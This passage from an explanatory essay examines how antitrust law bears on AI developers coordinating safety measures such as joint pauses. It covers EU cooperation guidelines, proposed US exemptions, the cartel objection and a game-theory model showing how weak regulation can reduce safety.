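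The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors include a chapter on sustainability agreements. It gives companies some assurance when they set a common standard that is open to all and exchange no more sensitive information than necessary. The standard must not significantly raise prices or reduce quality, unless the participants together have 20 per cent of the market or less. Participants must be free to exceed the standard, and they may not force it on companies that don't want to join. A pledge that penalises outsiders would fail that last condition. Its participants could still seek the exemption under Article 101, but without the assurance the chapter gives.

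The guidelines mainly concern environmental and social goals, so developers would have to argue that preventing an AI disaster counts as one. The benefits must also reach customers in the restricted market, though other people can benefit too. Developers could reasonably argue that their customers would be among the victims of a global catastrophe. They would find it harder to show how much a particular delay reduced the risk.

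### Safe harbours and exemptions

In an earlier article, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026), Felstead set out several ways to protect safety work. An existing US law on joint research requires courts to apply the rule of reason to qualifying projects, and limits damages to actual losses if the companies notify the government. The law excludes agreements to restrict output, so Congress would have to amend it to cover a pause. Felstead suggests requiring such a pause to be temporary, open to review and tied to a specific danger.

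Another model is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, drew on it for a bill they introduced in July 2026. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) describes an "affirmative defense", under which companies accused of breaking antitrust law would have to prove that they cooperated in good faith and only to address a defined AI security risk.

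The Office of Senator Banks (2026) emphasised defence against China and said that the bill would keep the existing rules on price fixing and monopolies. PRIA, a service that summarises legislation, describes a Senate bill as also covering agreements to delay or limit AI. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department, and courts could stop cooperation that harmed competition or made AI less secure. Representative Bob Latta proposed the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* for the annual defence bill. It would go further than a legal defence by declaring that companies do not violate antitrust law when they exchange information to coordinate certain delays for security reasons. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had also secured a narrow exemption in that year's defence legislation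 before later negotiations.

Supporters of the July bill, including Schnabel and Crane (2026) in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, argue that legal doubt deters useful cooperation even when a court would allow it. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, replies that developers already have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests. Both views can be right, because sharing test results carries much less legal risk than agreeing to delay a product.

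#### The cartel objection

Companies have often used safety as a reason to exclude competitors. In 1980 steel producers feared that a widely used US electrical code would approve plastic conduit, the pipe that protects wiring in buildings. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against the change, which lost by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court later held that antitrust law applied to their campaign.

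A slowdown could similarly protect the leading developers from newcomers. In *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, Godoy (2026) quoted Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, who said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. Giving his personal opinion, Ferguson feared that they wanted barriers to entry. The following month, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported similar criticism from the administration. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a "ruse".

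The developers' motives are hard to judge from the request alone, since a sincere company and a would-be cartel would ask for the same exemption. How they respond to conditions on the exemption is more informative. A company mainly worried about safety should be willing to accept outside tests, an end date, public records and a ban on discussing prices. It would also have less reason than a cartel to object to letting newcomers well behind the frontier keep developing their models.

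Antitrust specialists have mostly preferred guidance to an exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collects anonymous expert opinions. Most contributors opposed a special law, but several wanted the Justice Department to issue business review letters, which tell a company whether the department currently intends to challenge a particular plan. One contributor warned that if safety could excuse a loss of competition, other political goals might soon excuse it too.

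Guidance would be easier to correct than a statute, but it would protect developers less. A business review letter does not stop customers or state governments from suing, and customers brought the case against the four developers. A company about to deposit a large bond would probably want a statute. But a statute that permitted joint delays might not permit a boycott of outsiders, in which case developers could lawfully pause together but would lack a strong way to recruit holdouts.

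### Legislation as the enforcer

If Congress required every frontier developer to stop at certain danger thresholds, the companies would not need to agree with one another. Felstead points out that obeying a law is not a conspiracy, though he thought Congress was unlikely to pass such a law soon. Competitors may also lobby for such a law together. In 1961 the Supreme Court ruled that railways had not violated the Sherman Act by jointly lobbying for laws that would hurt the trucking industry.

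Companies may want a law that restricts them. In the ten-developer example, a law requiring all ten to take the precaution would leave every developer better off than either members or outsiders are when only four join. Each would do better still if it alone were exempt from the law.

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, found a similar preference in a model of two companies that work on the same product. One develops a general-purpose model, and the other adapts it for a particular use. Each can make it safer, and they share the revenue, which rises with the product's final level of safety. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If they split revenue equally, the model gives these results:

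| Legal minimum | Safety added by the developer | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Adapter's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.49 for the adapter only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the adapter | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With both minimums in place, the product is twice as safe and both companies earn more. They could not rely on an informal promise to meet the same minimums, because once the developer had added 0.5, the adapter would do best by adding only 0.25. That would raise the adapter's payoff to 0.3125 and leave the developer with 0.125. The developer would foresee this and add less. The law acts as a commitment device because it lets each company count on the other to meet its minimum.

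The weaker rule makes the final product slightly less safe than it would have been with no rule. The developer knows that the adapter must reach 0.49 in any case, so it stops contributing and leaves the adapter to bear the whole cost. Laufer and colleagues proved that, in the version of their model that considers only safety, some weak rule reduces safety whenever the two companies share revenue. The reduction is greater when the developer receives a larger share.

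These two companies are partners rather than rivals, and they could often solve their problem with an ordinary contract, which antitrust law would treat less harshly than a contract between rivals. The model also assumes that buyers pay more for a safer product and that the regulator punishes every violation strictly. Buyers may pay little for safeguards that mainly protect strangers, which would make developers less eager for a law. But the warning about weak rules could still apply to frontier developers. If lawmakers regulated only the businesses that use AI models, a developer might leave more of the safety work to customers who cannot inspect how it trained the model.

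A law would bind domestic developers that refused to sign a contract, but, like a contract, it would be hard to apply to developers abroad. It could also favour large companies, as Ferguson fears. If compliance cost $50 million a year, it would take 5 per cent of a company's annual revenue if that revenue were $1 billion, but only 0.1 per cent if it were $50 billion. Lawmakers could exempt smaller developers until their models became dangerously capable, if regulators could test for that before release.
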